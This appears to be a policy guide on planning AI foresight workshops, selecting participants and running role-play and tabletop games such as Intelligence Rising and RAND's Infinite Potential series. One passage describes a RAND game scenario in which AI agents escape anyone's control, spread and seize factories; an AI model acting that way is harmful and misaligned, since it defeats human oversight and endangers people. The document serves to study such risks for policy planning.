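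Facilitators sat in the breakout rooms, and two organisers kept to a minute-by-minute plan, known as a run of show. Each group had shared slides with instructions, an example and blank templates to fill in. The slides served as the record, and the organisers could check them to see which group was stuck and send somebody to help without interrupting the others.

Techdirt calls the event a striking success and cites enthusiastic feedback, though that is the organisers' own verdict. Two weeks were enough partly because much of the work was already done. The World Economic Forum had started the series in April 2020, and over 150 experts eventually took part, according to its *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (2021). Techdirt's team had already run a one-day scenario session on the future of work, with cards it had designed for the purpose. The output was also raw material for a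 film competition, so it didn't have to withstand a budget committee's scrutiny.

Filled-in templates record what a group decided but not the objections raised along the way, which are often the most useful part of the record when testing a policy. If there are enough staff, each group should have a note-taker as well as a facilitator, because it's hard to draw out a quiet participant while writing down what a loud one has just said. Notes should give each claim, the reason for it and who disagreed, identifying people by profession if the meeting is confidential. Good ideas that don't belong to the current exercise can go on a separate sheet so that they don't derail it. Batalis and colleagues recommend something similar for future workshops.

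A workshop with 16 participants in four groups needs four facilitators, four note-takers and a timekeeper. If the ministry can't find nine people, it can run two groups of eight with five staff, but each participant will have half as much time to speak.

### The weeks before and after

Most of the work happens before or after the day of the workshop. This calendar is plausible for the ministry if two officials can spend about half their time on the work.

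| When | Task | Who |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 weeks before | Agree the question and the decision that depends on it; fix the date | Organiser and the senior official who will decide |
| 11 to 8 weeks before | Interview about ten people; list and score the drivers | Organiser and writer |
| 8 to 4 weeks before | Draft the scenarios; get comments in writing from a few outsiders | Writer |
| 3 weeks before | Try out every exercise on colleagues with a stopwatch | Facilitators |
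| 1 week before | Send the scenarios, background pages and a short survey | Organiser |
| The day | Run the groups; take notes | Facilitators and note-takers |
| Within 2 days | Write up each group's notes while people still remember | Note-takers |
| 2 weeks after | Send the record to participants for correction | Organiser |
| 4 weeks after | Give the senior official a revised plan, with reasons | Organiser and senior official |

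A language model could speed up the drafting. Most of the 167 foresight experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) already use AI in their work.

The calendar includes the senior official at both the start and the end because GO-Science argues that an exercise has influence when decision-makers take part in it, instead of just receiving a report. It suggests interviewing them at the start. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives an example of such involvement from a small AI company, where a workshop on the EU's AI Act used no scenarios but its organiser faced the same shortage of time. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, first reduced the relevant articles to 14 requirements. He then met the chief technology officer twice, to win approval and to fit the requirements to the developers' work. At the workshop, three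 groups, balanced by knowledge and seniority, each took a third of the material.

Jarvers was studying a process he was also responsible for, so he asked an outside researcher to co-facilitate. The ministry should do the same if the organiser wrote the laboratory plan, because participants will find it awkward to tell the author that the plan fails.

The weeks after the workshop are the easiest to neglect. James Ancell, head of futures work at the UK's Joint Data and Analysis Centre, commented in GO-Science's *Update the Futures Toolkit* (2023) that the final step to action is "too often missed, or rushed". By then the facilitators have gone back to their normal jobs, and nobody has booked time for writing. The organiser can avoid this by reserving the four weeks after the workshop when sending the invitations.

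### How soon AI scenarios go out of date

Brundage, Avin and their co-authors took a year to publish their report after the misuse workshop of February 2017. Early drafts anticipated that AI would produce fake media. Shortly before publication, a Reddit user's videos that put celebrities' faces into pornography started a craze for what became known as deepfakes. The workshop had not considered one of the most damaging uses that followed, in which people made such videos of private individuals as revenge.

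Other sets of scenarios have lasted somewhat longer. The World Economic Forum published the report from its positive-futures series in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GO-Science replaced its 2023 scenarios after three years. But the Centre for Future Generations had to revise one ending before publication because of DeepSeek's model. From so few cases, it seems reasonable to guess that an AI scenario stays usable without changes for a year or two.

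Drivers seem to stay useful longer than the stories built from them. GO-Science kept its five headings in 2026 and added a sixth. Brundage's question of whether governments treat AI as a security matter is still a good one. But the answer that AI research is mostly open would get far less support today, because leading developers publish little about how they train their best models. A team should keep its scored list of drivers so that it can build new stories from it in weeks.

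When events settle a critical uncertainty, some of the scenarios become useless. Suppose that in 2027 the leading developers stop giving foreign testers access. Two of the four scenarios in the ministry's matrix assumed continued access, so they no longer apply. The other two differ only in how far open-weight models trail the best ones. The team can treat the loss of access as fixed and build a new matrix from the open-weight gap and a driver it had kept in reserve, relations between the United States and China. This revision might take two staff a couple of weeks, and the ministry would again have four futures to test its plan against.

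Sometimes an old report needs only a date and a warning. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, still gives students the Forum's 2021 report, with a note that it predates ChatGPT. BlueDot also tells them that experts seem to have since changed their predictions about when AI could do most intellectual work, and asks them to bear this in mind in one section. That is enough for students, who want to see the range of ideas, but an official who has to spend money needs a corrected version. Any organiser can make a report easier to correct by printing on the cover the date when the writers stopped collecting evidence and the three or four facts about the present that every scenario takes for granted.

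Before each use, the organiser can check whether the scenarios still hold by comparing only the opening year of each with the news. If a starting fact they share has turned out to be wrong, every scenario goes wrong in its first year, and discarding them is quicker than patching them. If they are used uncorrected, participants will spend the morning pointing out what has changed. If the scenarios still hold, the briefing can include five minutes on what has happened since the team wrote them.

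Old scenarios are worth keeping. Brundage suggests that participants return to theirs over the years and note which parts came true. Doing this once a year would take the ministry's officials about an hour, and before writing the next set they would learn which kinds of change they tend to miss.

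## Choosing who takes part

In the usual scenario workshop, as Abdelwahed and colleagues describe it, a small group of experts chooses the drivers and writes the stories. Organisers often hear that they should invite a more diverse group. This advice is hard to follow because people give it for three different reasons, and each leads to a different guest list. A mixed group may know more than a uniform one, its members may disagree more about what to assume, and people whom a policy affects may deserve a say in it, whether or not they add any facts.

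### Three reasons and three guest lists

| Reason for diversity | Whom the ministry would invite | How it would find them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More knowledge | A model tester, a lawyer, a police cybercrime officer, the person who runs a hospital's computers | List the facts that the scenarios depend on, then look for someone who knows each one |
| More disagreement | People who differ on whether developers will still grant access in 2029 | Ask candidates for their views before inviting them |
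| A fair say | Patients, hospital staff, small firms that would have to submit models for testing | Draw lots, or let patients' groups and trade unions choose their own representatives |

An organiser who wants knowledge can stop inviting people once new ones stop adding facts, and can interview some people for half an hour instead of inviting them. Age, sex and ethnicity matter here only where they change what somebody knows, and rank matters even less. The ministry's hospital story needs someone who knows what a ward does when its computers fail, and a night nurse probably knows that better than the hospital's director.

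Job titles are a poor guide for an organiser who wants participants to disagree. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report on a workshop they held in Britain about AI systems that remember their users and interact with them over long periods. They chose five senior university researchers, four officials from regulators, and four people from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. The 13 participants had expertise in law, economics, computer science, behavioural science and ethics, but they seldom disagreed. One of the few disputes was over whether AI might encourage critical thinking instead of weakening it. Pi and colleagues say the participants probably agreed so often because they had been asked for general challenges, not predictions of particular harms, and because most worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI, while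 few built AI tools.

One workshop can't separate these explanations, but an organiser can act on both. The ministry could ask 30 candidates how likely it is that the leading developers will still admit foreign testers in 2029, and how likely it is that a state laboratory could prevent an attack like the one on the hospitals, then invite some people from each end of the range. If all 30 answers are close together, the organiser has probably asked only one circle of colleagues and should look for candidates elsewhere.

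Patients have a right to a fair say, so the organiser can't drop them because an interview with one of them produced nothing new. They also need some influence over the result, which most studies don't offer. In their review of scenario studies in computing, Barnett and colleagues sorted 59 papers by how much control participants had. In 21, participants only ranked or commented on what the researchers had prepared, and in another 13 they could also change it. In 17, they helped create the material, with the researchers still in charge. Participants controlled the whole process in only five. In one of these, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked together through their communities and discussed which technologies would help them.

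The ministry can't let 16 guests set its budget. The invitation should promise at most that the ministry will change the plan where they find a fault, and explain in writing why it has rejected their other suggestions.

The three lists don't overlap much. Most leading developers are American, so a search for people who understand them will turn up many Americans, who have no claim to a say in another country's budget. Dividing the seats equally among the three reasons would leave about five for each. The ministry would probably do better to choose one reason for the workshop and address the others through interviews, surveys or a separate meeting.

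### What a small group can and cannot show

Suppose that people who need regular hospital treatment make up 15% of the public, and that the ministry draws its guests by lot. Each guest then has an 85% chance of not being such a patient. The chance that a table of five has no patients is

0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44,

and the chance that a room of 20 has none is 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04.

| People drawn at random | No patients | Exactly one | Two or more |
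| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 44% | 39% | 16% |
| 16 | 7% | 21% | 72% |
| 20 | 4% | 14% | 82% |

A room of 20 will have three patients on average. If the organiser splits it into four tables, at least one table has no patient, and the other three may have one each. A lone patient easily becomes the spokesperson for all patients, and nobody else at the table can say whether the account is typical. Seating two of the three patients together would help, but would leave two tables without any.

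An organiser who doesn't want to rely on luck can invite three patients. But neither random selection nor hand-picking lets the workshop measure public opinion. If three of 20 randomly chosen guests oppose the laboratory, the true share in the country could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The ministry would need to ask roughly 550 people to reduce the margin to three percentage points either way. If it chose the 20 by hand, it can't calculate a margin, and if it chose them for their disagreements, rare opinions will look common.

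Finding out that people hold a view takes far fewer participants than estimating how many hold it. If one person in 20 would raise a certain worry unprompted, a random group of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 100 has a chance of over 99%. The ministry might therefore ask 100 randomly chosen people for written comments before it brings 16 experts together for a discussion.

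### Asking lay people to write scenarios

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of EU countries to write a short story, set five years ahead, about how generative AI could harm the news. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 people who had worked in jobs such as journalism, copywriting or creative writing, and 52 who worked in information technology. Each had to write at least 1,000 characters, then say what could prevent the harm and who should be responsible for preventing it.

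In an online trial with 30 people in the Netherlands, writers had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, so the researchers told news consumers to write about a news consumer and technology workers to write about a developer. They later discarded 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that looked machine-written, which left 119.

All three groups wrote about lost jobs and about readers who can't tell fact from fiction. Some harms appeared in only one group's stories. For example, only news consumers raised copyright, as in a story about a man who recognises his own drawing, reused without his permission. Such gaps are weak evidence of a real difference between the groups. Even if 5% of technology workers would think of copyright, there is an 11% chance that none of the 43 in the final sample would mention it.

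The stories are better evidence of what there is to worry about. The researchers sorted the harms in them into 50 types under ten themes. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) describes a later attempt to have the language model GPT-4 write similar scenarios. Given only the ten themes, GPT-4 came up with fewer harms, in less detail, than when given the full list drawn from the lay writers' stories. This comparison was informal, made while the researchers were trying out instructions, but it suggests that the stories contained something the model didn't readily supply.

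The same researchers ran a similar study in the United States, *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), which didn't ask specifically for harms. They recruited 135 people and report results for 106 stories about personal chatbots. In 47 stories, a chatbot benefited someone, for example by keeping them company or helping them at work. Forty described harm to individuals, and only five described a benefit to society as a whole.

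The American writers took 45 minutes on average and earned $9.75 each. At that rate, 135 stories cost about $1,300, which for many organisers is less than the cost of flying in one speaker. That figure excludes the recruitment firm's fee and the time it takes to read the stories.

Neither study recruited a cross-section of the public. In the European one, 84 of the 119 writers had a degree and 106 were white, and the average age in each group was between 30 and 35. Both studies recruited through the same online panel, which leaves out people who don't fill in surveys in their spare time. *My Future with My Chatbot* also cites surveys in which the people likely to suffer most from AI, such as those on low incomes, were the least likely to engage with it.

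A minimum of 1,000 characters also deters people who find writing hard. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) presents AI co-writing tools as a promising way to help non-experts imagine futures and turn them into stories. Both scenario studies included measures to keep such tools out, such as blocking copy and paste. This makes sense, because a researcher can't easily tell whether a worry in a story written with a chatbot came from the participant or the chatbot. Telephone interviews would probably be a better way to include people who struggle with writing, though they take more staff time.

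Lay people can also say who should act. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues gave 40 Americans short stories about harms from AI in the news and asked who should do what to prevent each one. The researchers condensed about 480 answers into 228 proposals, and 86 other people each rated a selection.

Government was the most popular choice in the first survey, with 27% of the proposals. But it accounted for only 10% of the proposals that raters placed in the top five for each harm, behind news publishers (36%), technology companies (22%) and schools (18%). One proposal, that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms, ended among the highest priorities for its topic. It came up only once in the first survey, so a facilitator who ranked ideas by how often people suggested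 them would have discarded it.

Each proposal received only about 16 ratings on average, and the researchers stress that their sample was not representative. The raters also approved of most of what they read, giving 6 or 7 out of 7 in two-thirds of their ratings. The ministry could use such a ranking to decide which proposals to discuss, but not to claim that the country wants them.

### Bringing lay people together

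People who write alone can't question or persuade one another. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) describes the Global AI Dialogues, a series of one-day meetings in the second half of 2024. There, 284 lay people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia discussed either generative AI or software that analyses faces. The organisers drew names at random from groups of similar registrants so that each table, usually of four to seven people, had a mix of ages, genders and knowledge of AI.

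Participants received reading material a week or two beforehand and tried out the tools on the day. Each group then took one use of the technology, such as face recognition in policing, mapped its possible consequences and voted on which mattered most. Finally, they described a future they would want and worked backwards to the measures needed to reach it, a method called backcasting.

In the closing survey, 93% of participants who had discussed generative AI and 96% of those who had discussed face analysis wanted legally binding rules. Participants in Germany and India were more critical of face analysis than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. These results may not represent the wider public, since the meetings averaged 47 participants per country and people who sign up for a day about AI probably differ from those who don't. The conditions participants set are more useful to policymakers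 than the percentages. For generative AI, they included privacy protection, accessibility and teaching people to use it reflectively.

### Who cannot come, and what helps

A self-employed carer loses a day's income by attending a workshop, while a think tank's researcher is paid to be there. At the $13 to $16 an hour that the online studies paid, a seven-hour day would cost the ministry roughly $90 to $110 per person. Paying everyone the same can also skew who takes part. When Kieslich and colleagues offered the same fee across the EU, a disproportionate number of the early replies came from poorer countries, where the money was worth more. They then set quotas for low-, middle- and high-income countries. In the Global AI Dialogues, each national team set the payment for its own country after consulting the researchers who had started the project.

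*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on how far developers should open up AI models, data and software to outsiders. A US government grant covered travel for about a third of the 75 people who registered, and one discussion group included people who joined online. Even so, most participants lived in the United States. Visas can be harder to arrange than funding, and the ministry's twelve-week calendar may be too short for a guest who needs one. The Global AI Dialogues avoided this problem by having researchers in each country run the meetings there.

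Local teams also translated the worksheets and adapted them to local conditions. Kieslich and colleagues let people write in their native language and translated the stories by machine, but they could invite only fluent English speakers because the instructions were in English. The ministry will also need to translate its invitations if it wants to hear from people who speak a minority language at home.

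Confidentiality rules protect some participants but hamper others. A company employee may have signed an agreement not to discuss unreleased models, and an official can't usually reveal a draft budget, so organisers often promise that nobody will quote a speaker by name. But the representative of a patients' group has to report back to its members. Participants can agree on a short public summary before the meeting ends, so that representatives have something to share. In a small meeting, leaving out names isn't always enough to hide who spoke, since there may be only one "nurse from a regional hospital" in the room.

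Technical vocabulary is a barrier even among professionals, and background reading doesn't remove it. At Smith and colleagues' workshop, groups that had received reading material still sometimes had to limit technical detail to keep everyone involved, and some participants were frustrated that they couldn't pursue an idea further. The organiser could have specialists discuss the technical questions at a separate meeting, then give the mixed group a list of their agreements and disagreements.

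Specialists from the United States and Europe are over-represented in much of this work, partly because organisers invite people they know. Brundage chose some of his Oxford participants because they were nearby. Smith and colleagues asked their guests to nominate others, which added 12 names to a list of 88. Asking for names early probably widens a list more, because most of the seats have gone by the time the first guests reply. Outsiders can also change the conclusions. At the Partnership on AI meeting, the American and global discussions produced different advice about training. The ministry might learn more from an official in another mid-sized country that depends on foreign developers than from a fourth speaker from Washington.

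### Who speaks once they are in the room

Barnett and colleagues cite uneven engagement as a known drawback of workshops. If eight people discuss a scenario for an hour and two senior participants speak for 40 minutes in total, the other six have just over three minutes each. The organiser has then heard mainly from two people, even though the guest list looks diverse.

Seniority does more harm when the junior person works for the senior one. A ministry analyst is unlikely to call the laboratory plan unworkable in front of the deputy minister who proposed it. The organiser can put them at different tables, ask the most junior person to speak first, and have everyone write down an answer before anyone talks. A deputy minister who wants to hear criticism could also stay away until the reports at the end of the day.

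Written proposals can also reveal disagreements that participants don't voice. Smith and colleagues kept the same groups of seven to nine together for three sessions and didn't seek consensus, because doing so tends to silence minority views. Participants still rarely contradicted one another openly. The researchers found most of the conflicts later, by comparing written proposals that couldn't easily coexist. For example, one called for a "safe harbor" to protect people who release open models, and another called for a liability regime covering foreseeable harms. A single group proposed both that openness should be compulsory and that some systems should stay closed to protect marginalised communities.

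An organiser who waits for an argument may wrongly conclude that everyone agrees. Before the last session, facilitators could lay out any notes that contradict each other and ask the people who wrote them to explain what they meant. In a policy test, this is probably a better use of 15 minutes than another round of ideas.

### Whether to invite AI companies

The strongest reason for inviting AI companies is that a few of them will make the decision the ministry is most uncertain about. People who have sat in release meetings know how a week's delay would affect the company, which government requests the lawyers refuse, and who can overrule them. Without them, the other participants have to guess, and may write a scenario in which a developer behaves unrealistically. Companies would also have to carry out any agreement on access, and they may be more willing to make it work if their staff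 have helped find its faults. Participants at Pi and colleagues' workshop disagreed little, which also suggests that a group may miss disagreements when few of its members build AI.

One reason to keep AI developers out is their financial interest. Barnett and colleagues, in their study of lay proposals, note doubts about how well a company that profits from AI can assess the technology's effects. In a small meeting, nobody else can check what a company's employee says about an unreleased model. Researchers who depend on a company for grants or access to its systems may keep their criticism to themselves. The ministry has another reason for caution. Testing its plan means listing all the ways the laboratory could fail, and a developer that wanted to avoid inspection could use that list.

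Neither argument depends on company staff being dishonest. An engineer can answer every question truthfully and still never think of a future in which the state shuts down the company's main product. Shell's planners sincerely believed in energy conservation, and that belief also suited Shell.

The ministry would probably do best to involve companies while it builds the scenarios and leave them out when it tests the plan. It could interview staff at three or more competing developers and ask them to check the drafts for technical mistakes, while officials decide what to change. If the purpose were to negotiate an access agreement, the companies would have to take part throughout. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct industry ties but had a former OpenAI employee on its panel. Former employees can speak more freely than current staff, but their knowledge goes out of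 date quickly, some left after a quarrel, and some still own shares. All participants, including academics, should state their employer, recent grants and relevant shareholdings.

"Industry" also covers firms whose interests conflict. A start-up that builds on open-weight models may want the state to test the large developers more strictly, and a hospital's software supplier may care mostly about who pays after an attack. Inviting one large developer to represent them all would have the disadvantages of both policies.

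### When the organisers have already fixed the frame

Inviting a diverse group can make a decision look more open than it was. Organisers choose the question, the topics and the worksheets, participants fill in the worksheets, and the report then presents the result as the view of a wide range of people. Kieslich and colleagues quote other researchers with a similar concern, who argue that an assessment's findings depend on its questions, and therefore on who chooses them.

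The organisers of the Global AI Dialogues picked three topics for each technology beforehand and supplied cards listing risks from the academic literature. Groups discussed measures if they thought the technology could be part of a desirable future. Their answers show what people want done about AI after being asked to spend a day on it, but not whether they would have put AI near the top of their government's list of problems.

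Barnett and colleagues documented how their choices narrowed the scope of their study. They started from the 50 harms in the earlier lay stories and ranked them with a formula that gave severity twice the weight of each of three other scores. A policy expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. "Opinion monopoly" was one of the harms dropped, so none of the 126 participants proposed a remedy for it. The researchers also removed proposals that no policy could carry out, such as families stepping in to help relatives addicted to AI content.

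The ministry would make the same mistake if it asked patients how the testing laboratory should work but not whether they would rather spend the money on the hospitals' computer security.

Somebody has to narrow the question, but that doesn't give the organisers the sole right to do it. The trial participants in the Netherlands had trouble until the researchers narrowed the task, and strangers who meet for six hours would get little done without some frame.

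Another reply is that participants push back, though in these studies they did so within the frame they were given. The Americans in the stakeholder study assigned responsibilities to schools and trade unions, which laws such as the EU's AI Act largely overlook. Smith and colleagues expected their groups to converge on one vision, but the groups produced several. The openness workshop drew its participants from people with experience of open-source software and of AI and social justice, and part of its funding came from Mozilla, which makes open-source software. Its participants argued about whether openness should be compulsory or conditional, but they were unlikely to conclude that openness was a mistake.

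Organisers can also consult people before they settle on the questions. Ullstein and colleagues had earlier surveyed 1,070 lay people about AI and asked 61 policymakers and advisers what they wanted to learn from lay people. Asking policymakers makes it more likely that somebody will use the answers, but it ties the questions more closely to what officials already have in mind. The ministry could instead show its draft question to five or six patients and nurses twelve weeks before the workshop, while the question is still easy to change.

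How much say participants need over the question depends on why they were invited. A nurse who comes to explain what happens on a ward during a computer failure doesn't need to have chosen the question, but a patient who comes for a fair say needs some power over it. A ministry deciding whether to build a laboratory could set aside the first 20 minutes for participants to say what they would rather discuss, publish their answers with its response, and let anyone attach a dissent to the final report. If it has already decided to build the laboratory, it should invite people who can improve the design, and not tell patients that it is consulting them on whether to build it.

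## Playing a scenario out in role-play and tabletop games

In a role-play or tabletop exercise, the ministry's guests take on roles and their decisions shape part of the future, whereas in a workshop they speak for themselves about a future that someone else has mostly written. In the hospital story, for example, developers cut off foreign governments in 2028. Workshop participants read this and discuss what it would mean. In a game, one player runs a developer and decides whether to cut them off, and might do so because the player running the ministry has just published an embarrassing test result. The developer's player may also know something that the ministry's player doesn't, such as that thieves have copied the developer's best model. The ministry's player has to act without knowing this, and then respond to what the other players did in the meantime.

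One person can't easily imagine how several parties will react to one another. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, cite research in which both experts and novices predicted the outcomes of conflicts very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. People who took the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided. But the research compared role-play with unaided guessing, not with a well-run workshop, and it needed conflicts whose outcomes were known, so nobody can yet check a game about advanced AI in this way.

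### When a game is worth building

Avin and colleagues take their conditions for a worthwhile role-play from Edward Parson and J. Scott Armstrong. The outcome should depend on several parties' decisions, nobody should have a clear list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. Big changes should be likely, since people can extrapolate small ones from the past. The parties should be in conflict, because opposition pushes players towards ideas they wouldn't have had alone.

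Estimating how long it takes to train 40 testers meets almost none of these conditions, so a spreadsheet is enough. A law compelling developers to grant access probably meets them all, because developers might comply, sue, leave the market or ask Washington to retaliate, and each would watch what the others did.

Games also differ in how much time and staff they need. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe the least demanding kind, a decision game, in which a facilitator reads out a situation and asks players what they would do and why. It can be finished within one or two hours, and the players' answers feed the discussion but don't usually change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week, needs several umpires and note-takers, and takes months or sometimes a year or more to plan. A tabletop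 exercise falls between the two. Professional wargamers often use quick decision games to work out what a tabletop exercise should contain, and the ministry could try the same with colleagues before it writes any rules.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as an exercise with almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the facilitator decided what happened next. Each game covered four to 16 years in four to eight turns. Avin and his co-designers told players to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a basic income that kept most people content, and press reports that somebody had built AGI. The sources'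 confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

The designers had tried the game at more than 30 events by the time they presented it at a conference in February 2020. The free-form version was flexible, but the result depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world, and the games varied too much for anyone to see patterns. They therefore built a structured version during a five-day session in Oxford in 2019. Its eight players took the roles of the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research of Alphabet and Tencent.

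The later version, which the designers moved online during the pandemic, has four teams, two of them governments and two of them technology companies, usually with two or three players each. A turn represents about two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate. They can make any promise they like and break it later.
2. Each team chooses two "policy actions" and describes them in its own words. It might propose a treaty, recruit a rival's researchers or blockade a port. The limit of two forces teams to decide what deserves their attention.
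3. Each team assigns its research capacity to projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by acting in ever more complex environments. A team has to complete the earlier levels before it can reach the later ones. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret.
4. The facilitator resolves all the actions at once, so nobody can wait to see what the others do. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which influence the results, and dice settle much of what remains uncertain.
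5. The facilitator announces the public results, gives teams their secret results privately, and describes the new "concerns", meaning the harmful side effects of AI products. Unsolved concerns and hostile acts lower a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

The top level of the tree leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone. Suppose three teams deploy in the same turn and each has a 70% chance of a safe system. The chance that all three are safe is

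0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

Afterwards the facilitator reveals the secrets, and players discuss how well their roles did and which rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues consider this debrief crucial, partly because players can fill gaps in the facilitator's knowledge.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when companies did their research in public, they almost always ended up racing one another. Government teams mostly reacted to problems that the previous generation of AI had caused. Some were still working on misinformation while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Global stability typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

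In quite a few games, the team that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it deploying transformative AI. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not.

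No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew a lot about AI risk, and company teams often spent earlier turns lecturing governments about it.

The games that went well usually included years of trust-building and an agreement the parties could verify. Pausing before the top of the technology tree also often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought this caution might be less realistic.

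The experience also changed the facilitators' views. They came to fear a military strike by whichever country was losing the race, and to think rival governments would need guarantees of each other's autonomy before anyone deployed the technology. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race if such a guarantee was in place. But they formed these views by watching mostly European and American players act as China. They admit that players' confidence in a role may have little to do with how accurately they play it, and that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

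### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND used a format called "The Day After..." to study nuclear proliferation, and later to study attacks on information systems in the exercises behind its *Strategic Information Warfare*. It now uses a version for AI, called Infinite Potential. A game lasts two hours, typically has ten to 16 players, and requires no preparation.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give the fullest description of such a game in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Players take the roles of the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and represent their departments' interests without having to imitate any real office-holder. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months after the day of the game, in a world otherwise much like the present.

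In the opening turn of "Robot Insurgency", an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has taken over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, debate the options and recommend a response to the president. The game then moves forward a week, and they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading and seizing factories. The players advise the president again and then reconsider their earlier advice. In some games, they also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

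A note-taker records the issues that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they thought somebody should already have written. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report.

Less depends on the players' moves here than in Intelligence Rising, because they all advise the same president and the second briefing is written in advance. This makes the meeting closer to a decision game than to a contest, though players still have to make decisions with partial information and defend them to colleagues with different responsibilities. Because the format is short and cheap, RAND can repeat it often. Rich Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour game. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*,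 the centre behind the games has now run hundreds of simulations.

### What players asked for

RAND published its first after-action reports in October 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have already built it and asks the government for help. Over six runs, players wanted above all to know whether such claims were true. Their advice followed from what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

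*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published on 6 April, describes ten games about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus made with AI. The 119 participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on dangerous people and groups, and gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

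RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* presents a scenario in which a Chinese influence campaign exploits American anger about AI and job losses and escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They found that the campaign worked whether or not its messages were convincing, because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies.

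The largest report on the economy is RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as demands for public spending rose. The report's recommendations include emergency spending powers that take effect when job losses reach a threshold, and government experts who can evaluate advanced AI without relying on the developers' reports. RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then reviewed the result.

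*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in a crisis depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations were too slow to help. It suggests using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. The ministry has the same problem, but its draft plan relies on training staff and doesn't yet use the state's purchasing power.

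Two more RAND reports cover games played up to February 2026. One is on five scenarios, and the other is on games held in Europe or using European scenarios.

| Source | Scenarios | Games | When played |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shenk and colleagues | Viral Uplift | 10 | Before April 2026 |
| RAND | Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| RAND | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
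| RAND | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| RAND | Games in Europe or with European scenarios | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |

The game counts in this table can't be added together because the reports may include some of the same games. Two reports cover 26 games each, but both include the Business and Civil Society scenario, and one report's period falls entirely within the other's. If the report with the longer period includes every game of that scenario played in that time, the two reports together cover between 30 and 51 different games, not 52. The 17 European games may overlap with both.

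### How much of a finding comes from the script

Players' conclusions may depend on the script, which limits how well an official at the ministry could use these reports to support the laboratory. Players do keep asking for governments that can judge AI systems for themselves, but in "Two Moonshots" a company makes a huge claim that nobody at the table can check, so it is unsurprising that they asked for a way to check it. "Robot Insurgency" hides the attacker's identity for an hour, and players in every run concluded that rapid attribution was essential. In "Viral Uplift", players faced with a pandemic asked for early warning of pandemics. Any of these conclusions may be right, but when every group reaches the same one from the same script, we can't tell whether it would hold in other crises.

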